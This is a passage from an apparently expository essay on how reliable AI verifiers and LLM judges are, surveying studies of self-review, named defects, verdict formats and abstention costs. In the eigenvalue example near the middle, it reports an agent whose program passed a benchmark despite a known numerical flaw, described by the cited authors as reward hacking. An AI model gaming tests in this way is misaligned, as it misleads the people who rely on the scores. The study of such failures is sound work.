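Newer models may differ more in the errors they make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Depending on the models' error rates, these overlaps could reflect independent errors or moderately correlated ones. If overlap is the number of items both models in a pair got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two verifiers with independent errors would overlap by about 18% when each is wrong on 30% of items, and by about 11% when each is wrong on 20%.

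### Making the reviewer more independent

Supporters of automated review reply that developers can restore some independence, for example by starting a fresh session. The model then can't see the earlier conversation, which might have led it to defend its work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that the model had written, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that matched one. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. Song excluded one run because its records couldn't be verified. With that run included, the fresh session's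 advantage over the single review would also have been statistically significant.

Reviewing an answer in a fresh session may therefore work better than reviewing it again in the same conversation, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating its errors. The medical study used fresh sessions and hid the source of each answer, and all six models still favoured their own errors.

The case for using a different model is stronger, since Jin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found that models were worst at rejecting their own errors. However, that model also has to be good at reviewing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same 30 items to models from other companies. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4,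 so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. Planted errors are also a poor test of independence, because they aren't the mistakes Claude makes on its own.

Giving the same model a different task can help too. Jin and colleagues had a model turn its original answer and a competing one into a narrow question about the image. The model then answered that question without seeing either answer, and its observation determined which one to keep. On average, this cut false accepts from about 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that false rejects rose from about 16% to 38%. Even with more false rejects, an accept became better evidence that an answer was right.

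Access to tools could restore much more independence, because a calculator or a test run doesn't rely on the model's judgment. The evidence for this is good when the tool itself decides the verdict, as with the sound verifiers that Stechly and colleagues used. How much tools help is less clear when a model decides how to use them and interprets the results. In a small test, Jin and colleagues asked five models which half of an image contained a marked region. The models were correct 48% of the time without help and 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, which simulated a perfect measuring tool. An accurate but irrelevant coordinate didn't help. The relevant coordinate therefore improved the verdicts, but the models still often failed to use it.

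A model also has to choose the right tests. A reviewer that misses the requirement about empty lists is unlikely to run `average([])`.

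## Does naming a defect make a verdict more reliable?

If a reviewer runs `average([])` and reports a crash, anyone who doubts the report can repeat the call. Located defects can be checked in this way by definition. People who favour them often also claim that a verifier decides more accurately if it has to name a defect before it can reject. This doesn't follow from the definition and needs evidence, because a verifier could miss most errors even if all its objections were easy to check.

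Requiring a model to name a defect may make it check the output line by line instead of judging its general appearance. But a model might correctly rate an output as probably wrong without being able to point to the error, and a rule that allows rejection only for a named defect would then force it to accept the output. A model that has to list defects may also make some up.

Suppose the rule works only as a filter: the verifier decides as before, but any rejection without a confirmed defect becomes an acceptance. Of 1,000 outputs, 700 are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects 270 wrong outputs and 70 correct ones. If the filter removes half of the mistaken rejections and a fifth of the justified ones, 216 wrong outputs and 35 correct ones are still rejected. The share of rejections that are right rises from 79% to 86%, but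 the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 95% to 89%. The filter can never catch an extra wrong output. To make acceptances more reliable, the rule has to change how the verifier looks for errors.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Early research on critiques aimed to help human judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, a story is about Steve from the video game Minecraft, but the summary sets it in a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the summary should mention the game. People asked to list a summary's flaws found about 50% more when shown eight critiques from a model, and they took only slightly longer.

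Some of those extra flaws might not have been real, so the team also had people write misleading summaries with a known flaw. Other people found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms seem to have been about as sound as the rest.

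Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could describe the flaw. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, and the gap did not clearly close as models got larger. This counts against a strict naming rule, which would discard some correct suspicions. The models date from 2022, and newer ones may be better at explaining what they detect.

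In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. To get known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. In one task, ChatGPT made the error itself. It was asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and it wrote one that checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass, which a reader can confirm with a path such as `/safedir2/notes.txt`.

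CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. But it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The quoted code probably helped, because contractors could check those lines and delete wrong comments.

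The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. In the other 76%, the critique didn't substantially lower the rating, so most of CriticGPT's objections were mistaken or unimportant.

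### Right verdicts with the wrong defect

A critic may correctly reject an answer but name the wrong error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) scores the verdict and the description of the error separately. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts checked the solutions and described or located the errors. A model has to decide whether each solution is correct or flawed, then say what is wrong with the flawed ones. An LLM judge compares the model's description with the experts'.

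On difficult science questions with deceptive solutions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was much worse at identifying the error. These models are old, but GPT-5 showed a similar gap in *Hard2Verify*.

The programming part of *FindTheFlaws* includes arguments by GPT-4 about whether a program works. Among 648 arguments with the right verdict, programmers found problems in 323. That rate is probably not typical of GPT-4's ordinary reviews, because some of the prompts gave away the verdict, but it does show how easily a correct verdict can come with a bad argument. A developer who looks for the named defect and doesn't find it may overrule the reviewer and accept a program that is broken for another reason.

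A model's description of a flaw can differ from the experts' without being wrong, because a solution can have several flaws and two people can describe the same flaw differently. When a clinician took the medical part of the test, their description matched the reference for only 34% of the flawed answers. Scores based on these matches therefore depend on the reference descriptions and the judge as well as on the model's ability.

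### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that needs evidence both to reject and to accept. It checks the finished work of an AI agent in five steps:

1. A model reads the task, the record of the agent's commands and the final answer, and extracts the claims that the work depends on. It does this before any checks run.
2. Another model derives the requirements for the final result from the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the answer or the agent's record, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like passing the tests it was given. A critic then looks for results that would meet every requirement and still be wrong, or that would be right and break one.
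3. For each requirement, one model proposes a check and another runs it in a copy of the environment that the agent left behind.
4. A further model audits the evidence. It decides whether the check ran properly and settles the requirement, and it can order a repeat.
5. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to the audited evidence and computes the verdict. No model can award a pass.

For the averaging function, step 2 should produce the requirement about empty lists and step 3 should run `average([])`. The program in step 5 chooses among five verdicts:

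| Verdict | Evidence on the final result |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement holds, with conclusive evidence, and at least some of it comes from the delivered work |
| Supported | Every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited, for example because it relies on stated assumptions |
| Partial | Every check that ran succeeded, but a necessary one was impossible to run |
| Unverified | The evidence is insufficient, for example because a check crashed or only the agent's own record supports the result |
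| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result breaks a mandatory requirement |

Sun and colleagues tested this system against LLM-as-a-Verifier, which compares recorded attempts in pairs and scores each attempt. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna. For each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, each system had to pick an attempt that had passed the benchmark's tests from five recorded attempts. Every attempt had passed on 50 tasks and none had on three, so only the other 36 tasks could distinguish the two systems.

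Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded on 30 of those 36 tasks and the score-based verifier on 24. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the scores bunching together. Of the 180 scores for the mixed tasks, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 of the 36 tasks the top two attempts were less than 0.02 apart. Picking the best attempt depends only on the order of the scores, so bunching is a problem only if small random variations are enough to change that order.

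The advantage may also be smaller than six tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier got credit for a task if any of the attempts it tied for first place passed, but a user has to choose one attempt. A version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that uses token probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved about 78 of the 89 tasks, two fewer than Agent-as-a-Verifier. With 36 tasks, a lead of six is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the score-based verifier never succeeded where Agent-as-a-Verifier failed.

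### New evidence or a new form of verdict

Both systems used the same model, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference in their results, but two other differences could. Agent-as-a-Verifier had to tie its verdict to specific requirements, while the other system gave a score. Agent-as-a-Verifier also inspected files and ran programs in the reconstructed environment, while the other system only read a transcript of each attempt. A transcript can omit the deciding fact, such as a file's final contents. The gain may therefore come from the new evidence rather than from having to name what was wrong.

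An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the results of all the checks to a score-based verifier. If it also succeeded on 30 tasks, the evidence would explain the improvement. If it stayed at 24, the form of the verdict would matter more. Sun and colleagues leave tests of their system's individual components to future work, along with comparisons that give both systems the same amount of computation.

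Experiments by Stechly and colleagues suggest that evidence matters more than naming a defect. Naming the first error clearly added to the benefit of a sound verifier on only one of four tasks. This support is indirect because the experiments measured how well a generator used feedback, and the verifier's verdicts were correct whether or not it named an error.

Named defects may help a generator more when the work is long. Sun and colleagues also connected their verifier to an agent so that it received counterexamples while it was still working. The agent then solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. On one maths problem, its first answer was wrong by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted the answer with an analytical argument, and the agent corrected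 it. But some of the gain may come from extra work, because the agent had far more time than it did when working alone, and on the first two benchmarks the system sent it back to work if it tried to stop without a certificate.

### What Agent-as-a-Verifier got wrong

The six failures on the mixed tasks show that a verdict can come with detailed evidence and still be wrong. In two cases, the system verified a failed attempt because it used the agent's own output as the standard. In a database-recovery task, for example, it checked the contents against the database that the agent had repaired. In two others, it refuted the only attempt that passed because it read the task too literally. A video-processing task named three allowed libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a basic module that comes with Python. Confirming that the program imports `sys` doesn't establish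 that the task prohibits it.

In the remaining two cases, the system couldn't run the decisive checks. One needed an image-analysis model that couldn't run in the restricted environment, so every attempt ended as Unverified. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra corrected some errors on selected tasks, but Terra made the same mistakes about the database and `sys`.

The evidence is also slow to collect. Checking one attempt took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three minutes and cost $0.02. The score-based verifier made about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds.

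### A counterexample that anyone can check

One refutation shows what the extra work can achieve. The task was to write a program that finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and its eigenvector for any real matrix up to 10 × 10, faster than the NumPy library. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a non-zero vector v for which Av = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The program's results had to satisfy this equation within a small tolerance.

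For a 2 × 2 matrix with first row (a, b), the agent's program used v = (b, λ − a) whenever b was not zero. This formula is right in exact arithmetic, but computers round large numbers. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier reported a matrix with these approximate values:

- first row: −5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³
- second row: −0.53, 0.93

The true eigenvalue differs from a by less than 1, but near a the numbers that the computer can store are about 67 million apart. It therefore stores λ as exactly a. Then λ − a is 0, and scaling v to length 1 gives (−1, 0). Substituting this into the requirement gives:

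Av = (5.4 × 10²³, 0.53)

λv = (5.4 × 10²³, 0)

The second entries should match, but they don't. NumPy's own routine meets the requirement on this matrix, so the task was possible.

The program had earned full marks on the benchmark. The benchmark's correctness tests use a single random matrix of each size, with entries of ordinary magnitude, and its speed test doesn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues describe the program as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited the benchmark's scoring. It could also be a numerical oversight, although one of the agent's own stress tests had failed on a 2 × 2 matrix and the agent kept the formula anyway. The refutation holds either way, and a reader can check it by multiplying the numbers, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it found them. Someone who never uses such extreme matrices may not care about the defect, but they would be disputing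 the requirement rather than the calculation.

### Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django. Every patch passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The team labelled 35 correct and 55 wrong. Nearly all of the 55 were labelled wrong because they failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests.

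Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access. The prompt told them to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. These are the shares of wrong patches that they accepted:

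| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Every model did better with more effort, but even at the best setting the reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong patches. They rejected between two and seven of the 35 correct patches, depending on the setting.

When a reviewer rejected a wrong patch, it usually named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed. Across all nine settings, 146 of 205 such rejections named the defect, and another 23 named it in part. For Opus, the share of wrong patches that it rejected while naming this defect rose from 22% at low effort to 40% at high effort. The share also rose with effort for the other two models.

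The reviewers also seem to have invented few problems. Of their 27 rejections of correct patches, only one cited a defect that clearly didn't occur, and two others were impossible to verify. In 18 cases, the defect was real but Django's official fix had it too. This looks much better than CriticGPT's record, perhaps because the newer reviewers could run the code. In 216 of the 232 rejections, they gave a specific input with its result or a command they had run.

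However, reviewers often named a defect, decided it didn't matter and accepted the patch. Of the 257 reviews that fully named a wrong patch's defect, only 57% rejected the patch. The other 111 made up 38% of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch.

Some of those decisions may have been right. Shen and colleagues used a model to examine the labels, and it classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as cases where the original issue didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Without those 32, the evidence is too weak to conclude that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models. The reviewers still accepted between eight (Opus at high effort) and 17 (Haiku at low effort) of the 23 remaining patches.

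Claude 5.5 models also decided which reviews had named the right defect, and no person checked those decisions. The team corrected 11 labels after collecting the reviews, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels. Two of the three researchers are involved with Trust My Bot, a tool that includes an AI reviewer. This probably did not bias the results in the tool's favour, because the acceptance rates are unflattering. All the patches came from one well-known project, and Opus could often reproduce the official fixes from memory, so the rates may differ on private code.

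The experiment doesn't test whether naming defects improves accuracy, because every reviewer had to write up its findings. Testing this would require the same model to review the same patches with the same tools twice, once giving only a verdict and once naming a defect for every rejection.

### Why finding nothing proves less

One confirmed defect is enough to reject an output, even if the verifier missed others. Finding no defect is strong evidence that the output is correct only if the verifier would probably have found a defect had there been one. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches and 25 of the 55 wrong ones. Its acceptance of a patch therefore only about doubles the odds that the patch is correct, while its rejection multiplies the odds that the patch is wrong by nine to ten. The estimate for rejection is very rough because it depends on only two mistaken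 rejections.

Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus would reject about 91 wrong ones and 48 correct ones. A developer could go through those 139 rejections quickly, because nearly all would come with a specific problem to reproduce, and then decide whether each problem mattered. Opus would also accept about 76 wrong patches along with 785 correct ones. The developer could look for some of the wrong ones by checking the concerns that Opus had raised and then dismissed. To find the rest, someone would have to review the accepted patches again or run better tests.

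## What should a verdict say?

A developer who sees only the word "pass" next to the averaging function can't tell which requirement was checked, what the evidence was, or whether the check finished. A test may have called `average([])` and got `None`. But the test suite may contain only `average([2, 4, 6])`, or a model may have read the code and found nothing to criticise. In the worst case, the test for the empty list timed out, and the system reported "pass" because no test had failed.

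A verifier needs at least the verdicts accept, reject and abstain, so that the developer knows whether to use the output, fix it or find out more. A verifier that can only accept or reject can't correctly report an unfinished check. Accepting would certify an output that hasn't been shown to be correct, while rejecting would send the developer looking for a defect that may not exist.

A verifier may abstain because it has no evidence or because its evidence conflicts, and a single label for both would hide which follow-up is needed. If a fact-checker has no evidence of the year Clara Whitlock was born, a wider search may find some. If an encyclopedia gives her birthplace as York and her university gives it as Leeds, someone has to decide which source to trust or tell readers that the sources disagree.

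### True, false and unknown

Researchers in software verification have long used three answers. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which held its 15th edition in 2026, gives each competing tool a program and a property to check, such as "the program always terminates" or "adding signed integers never overflows". The answer is "true" if the property holds on every possible run and "false" if some run breaks it. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* counts any other outcome, including a crash, a time-out or running out of memory, as "unknown", so an unfinished check never counts as a pass.

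Competitors usually have to back an answer with a witness, a file that another program can use to check the answer. For "false", the witness describes a run that breaks the property, for instance with inputs that make a sum overflow. For "true", it contains facts that help to reconstruct the proof, such as a condition that holds every time a loop repeats. Separate programs called validators then try to confirm the witness. Beyer and Strejček (2026) explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that the organisers want checking a witness to be much easier than solving the original problem. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task. A validator gets 90 seconds for a "false" witness and, since 2026, five minutes for a "true" one, down from 15.

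A verdict of "true" is harder to back up than "false". Every category has a witness format for "false", but several have none for "true", including those for memory safety and for programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. In these categories, a "true" counts as correct if it matches the answer the organisers expect.

These are the points for each answer. The zero for "unknown" comes from the 2024 scoring table in Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, and the other scores have applied since 2021:

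| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

One wrong "true" cancels 16 right ones, and the scores also determine how sure a competitor should be before answering. If q is the chance that an answer is right, and validators would confirm the witness, the expected score for "true" is 2q − 32(1 − q). This is above zero only if q exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. The expected score for "false" is q − 16(1 − q), which gives the same threshold because the gain and the loss are both half as large. If validators might not confirm the witness, the threshold is higher, because a right answer could score nothing.

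### FinVerify

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, apply a similar approach to financial answers from AI models. Their system can check whether the sources were public by the relevant date, whether the numbers appear in them, whether the figures being compared have matching periods and units, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the answer uses the right formula. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first extracts the numbers, dates, units and supporting quotations. Ordinary software discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence, selects the checks that the answer requires, and combines their results:

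- Accept if every required check passes.
- Reject if any required check proves a violation.
- Otherwise abstain.

If a check relies on a learned model's judgement, a negative judgement counts as an abstention. It can prevent acceptance but can't cause a rejection by itself.

Abstaining on unconfirmed rejections is better than turning them into acceptances, as the filter in the previous section did. In that example of 1,000 outputs, the filter failed to confirm 89 rejections, and 54 of those outputs were wrong. If the verifier abstains on all 89 outputs, 95% of those it accepts are correct, compared with 89% under the filter, and its rejections are just as reliable as the filter's. However, somebody has to examine 89 more outputs.

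In one case, FinVerify rejected a model's answer that Texas Instruments had current assets of $8,946 million in the 2025 financial year. The model had correctly added four genuine figures from the company's filing, and their periods matched. But the formula that the company had filed with the US regulator adds five figures, including $4,804 million of inventory that the model left out, and gives $13,750 million. FinVerify's record of the rejection contains the five figures, the formula and the claimed total, so a reader can confirm the error with a calculator.

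Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge and with accepting every answer that contained a usable claim. The first three columns of figures show how many of the accepted answers were correct:

| | Accept everything | LLM judge | FinVerify | Share FinVerify decided | FinVerify's rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357 answers) | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 135 of 200 |
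| FinQA (600) | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 86.2% | 25 of 71 |
| TAT-QA (600) | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 4 of 17 |
| FinanceBench-67 (67) | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 74.6% | 11 of 17 |
| XBRLFiling (600) | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 94 of 111 |

The system did best on XBRLFiling, for which companies have filed both the figures and the formulas in machine-readable form. It accepted only one of the 96 wrong numerical answers there. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage and a table to work from and accepted more than half of the wrong numerical answers.

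The last column shows that a "proven violation" can be mistaken. On FinQA and TAT-QA, most of the answers that FinVerify rejected were correct. The software's deductions may be sound, but they start from details that a language model extracted. If the model assigns a figure to the wrong year, the software can report a mismatch that doesn't exist. Some of these cases may instead be disagreements about what counts as correct. Guan and colleagues converted units before labelling the FinQA and TAT-QA answers, while FinVerify can reject an answer for using the wrong unit. They don't analyse the false rejects in detail.

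The comparison with the judge also doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. On three of the benchmarks, FinVerify could consult company filings that the judge didn't see. The team designed the checks after studying the 190 wrong answers in Agent Finance Reasoning, then tested FinVerify on the same answers.

### One output with three requirements

To see how the rule works, suppose the averaging function has a third requirement: its results must match those of an old billing system, which the verifier can't access. The original function crashes on an empty list. The programmer repairs it:

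```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers) if numbers else None
```

FinVerify's rule would give these results:

| Requirement | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Return the average of a non-empty list | Pass | Pass |
| Return `None` for an empty list | Fail | Pass |
| Match the old billing system | Abstain | Abstain |
| **Verdict** | **Reject** | **Abstain** |

The verifier can reject the original without access to the billing system, because one failed requirement is enough. After the repair, it must rerun every check, since a repair can break something that worked before. The repaired function may well be correct, but the verifier can't accept it until somebody compares it with the old system or drops the requirement. A score based on the share of requirements met would rise from one third to two thirds, but it wouldn't show whether the function had failed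 the last requirement or nobody had checked it.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) labels each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown, and uses the labels to guide repairs. It treats reported violations as unconfirmed, so the model making the repair has to re-examine them. It also keeps the original answer as a candidate, because the repaired version may be worse. This method was more accurate than choosing among the initial answers in nine of 16 tests and less accurate in three. Other systems use finer verdicts. Agent-as-a-Verifier, for example, has five, which also separate conclusive evidence from limited evidence.

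### Judges that choose a side anyway

A model may fail to use a suitable verdict even when it is offered one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave LLM judges four options for each claim: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence. The judges often chose "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was "conflicting" or "insufficient".

One set of 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, and the judges received the evidence that its annotators had collected. The annotators had labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting and 35 as insufficient. A majority vote among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini chose a side on 28 of the conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Xu then tested four newer models individually, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. They also judged VitaminC-Mixed, a constructed set of 250 claims. For the 100 conflicting claims in it, the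 evidence combines a supporting and a refuting passage from Wikipedia. These are the shares of claims on which each model chose a side:

| | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, insufficient | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

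The prompt strongly encouraged the judges to use "conflicting". It listed when to use the label, told them not to label a mixed case "refuted", and gave three examples. When the prompt only named and briefly explained the four options, the judges chose a side on 59–64% of the conflicting AVeriTeC claims.

Two of the judges could often identify the conflict when Xu asked about it directly. In a fresh session, Xu asked each model to say whether the evidence contained substantial support for both sides and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found support for both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had originally chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Both rarely reported a conflict on claims they had correctly judged as supported or refuted. The other two models failed Xu's test of whether the question worked for them. These results don't prove that the models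 detected the conflicts while judging and disregarded them, because a direct question may draw attention to conflicts they had missed.

Asking the models to list the evidence on each side before judging helped three of the four. GPT-5.6 Terra then chose a side on 18% of claims with conflicting evidence, down from 29%. However, it also wrongly called the evidence conflicting on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%.

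The true error rates are uncertain because the "conflicting" labels may be unreliable. One claim with that label was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with 96% confidence, and many readers would agree. In a trial review of 20 claims, one person would have kept the "conflicting" verdict for three claims and another for two different ones. Xu didn't complete a larger review. Some of the conflicts in VitaminC-Mixed may also be updates rather than disagreements, because its passages come from before and after Wikipedia edits.

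### When to send an output to a person

Even with reliable labels, someone has to decide how much doubt justifies abstaining. This depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a false accept costs 10, a false reject costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. If c is the chance that an output is correct, the average costs are:

- accept: 10(1 − c), because a loss occurs only if the output is wrong
- reject: c, because a loss occurs only if the output is correct
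- human review: 0.5

If c is the probability that an output is correct, the expected loss is 10(1 − c) for accepting it, c for rejecting it and 0.5 for having a person review it. Accepting is therefore best when c is above 0.95, and rejecting is best when c is below 0.5. Between these values, a person should review the output. For example, when c is 0.8, the expected loss is 2 for accepting, 0.8 for rejecting and 0.5 for reviewing.

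The middle range shrinks as reviews become more expensive, and disappears when a review costs 10/11, or about 0.91. Above that price, the cheapest policy is to accept outputs with c above 91% and reject the rest.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer accepts one in ten wrong outputs, reviewing an output with c = 0.7 costs 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, while rejecting it costs only 0.7.

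The calculation is also reliable only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence in a group of answers, but only 85% are right. The expected loss from accepting them would be 1.5 per answer, three times that from reviewing them.

A reported defect can then be used to update the score. In Shen and colleagues' study of Django patches, a rejection by Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort multiplied the odds that a patch was wrong by nine to ten. Suppose a calibrated score gives a patch a 97% chance of being correct, or odds of about 32 to 1. If Opus rejects it, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, and the patch should go to a person. This assumes that Opus's errors are independent of the score among correct patches and among incorrect ones. The reviewer can start with the defect Opus named and, if it is real and breaks a requirement, reject the patch whatever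 its score was.

### Coverage and error

Critics of strict rules object that a verifier that often abstains leaves most of the work to people. Results from Pavlíček and colleagues' quotation-auditing procedure, the Tribunal, support this. It gave definite verdicts on 166 of the 300 claims, while the single judge gave them on 203, and the Tribunal's verdicts were only slightly more reliable (78% correct against 75%). The judge was right on 63 of the 132 claims on which the Tribunal abstained.

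One remedy is to use the strict verdict when there is one and the judge's verdict otherwise. This raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points in every combination that Pavlíček and colleagues tried, although the 3-point gain could be due to chance. In each combination, the Tribunal also replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones. Users would need to know which procedure produced each verdict, since the judge's verdicts don't come with audited quotations.

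The trade-off between coverage and error also appears in Xu's results. Without a confidence threshold, the panel of three judges chose a side on 113 of the 285 AVeriTeC claims and was wrong on 35 of them (31%). Requiring an average confidence of at least 90% left 82 such verdicts, 17 of them wrong (21%). The threshold removed 18 wrong verdicts and 13 right ones. Adding a separate check for mixed evidence removed another seven wrong verdicts and nine right ones, leaving 66, of which 10 were wrong (15%). Only 100 of the claims were labelled "supported" or "refuted", so higher coverage isn't always better here.

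Whether a verifier abstains too often depends on the costs. With the costs from the previous example, and a perfect reviewer for every abstention, FinVerify's results would give these totals:

| | FinVerify | LLM judge | A person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 308.5 | 1,212.5 | 178.5 |
| FinQA | 577.5 | 605 | 300 |
| TAT-QA | 462.5 | 490.5 | 300 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 54.5 | 122 | 33.5 |
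| XBRLFiling | 29 | 288.5 | 300 |

FinVerify has a lower total penalty than the judge on every benchmark, but it beats full human review only on XBRLFiling. On the other four, it accepts too many wrong answers when each one adds a penalty of 10, so abstaining more often could help. If the penalty for a false accept were only 1, FinVerify's total on Agent Finance Reasoning would fall to 119.5, well below the 178.5 for full human review.

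These totals also hold only if reviewers have time to do the work properly. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. If an abstention leads to that kind of approval, it may have the same effect as an accept.

### What to record

Reviewers can work faster if the verdict shows what is already settled. FinVerify records the result of each check, the evidence and authority behind it, and a code for any failure. A more general record should also identify the version of the output, explain each abstention and state what would resolve it. For the repaired averaging function, it might look like this:

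| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | `average`, second version |
| Specification | The programmer's request, plus the requirement to match the old billing system |
| Requirements met | `average([2, 4, 6])` returned 4; `average([])` returned `None` |
| Located defects | None found |
| Requirements not settled | Match with the billing system: the verifier had no access to it |
| What would help to settle them | The old system's results for last year's invoices |
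| Limits of the evidence | The tests tried only one non-empty list |
| Who or what checked | A test program; no model or person read the code |
| Confidence score | 80%, calibrated on the team's earlier functions |
| Verdict and rule | Abstain, because accepting requires every check to pass |
| Next step | Human review |

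## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass an imperfect check?

Developers often let a generator try again until an output passes. The record for the averaging function would look the same whether the generator had succeeded on its first attempt or after the tests had rejected 49 versions. Many developers also use a verifier's verdicts as rewards when they train a model. In both cases, the verifier no longer judges an ordinary sample of the generator's work, so its measured accuracy may not hold.

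### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a generator solves a particular problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so it passes 24% of the time. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes rises to more than 99%. But the first answer to pass still has a 5/24, or 21%, chance of being correct, however many attempts it took.

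Now suppose that half of a set of 1,000 problems are like this one, and that the generator solves the other half on 80% of its attempts. On these easy problems, 84% of attempts pass, and 95% of those are correct. If the generator stops at the first answer that passes, the results are:

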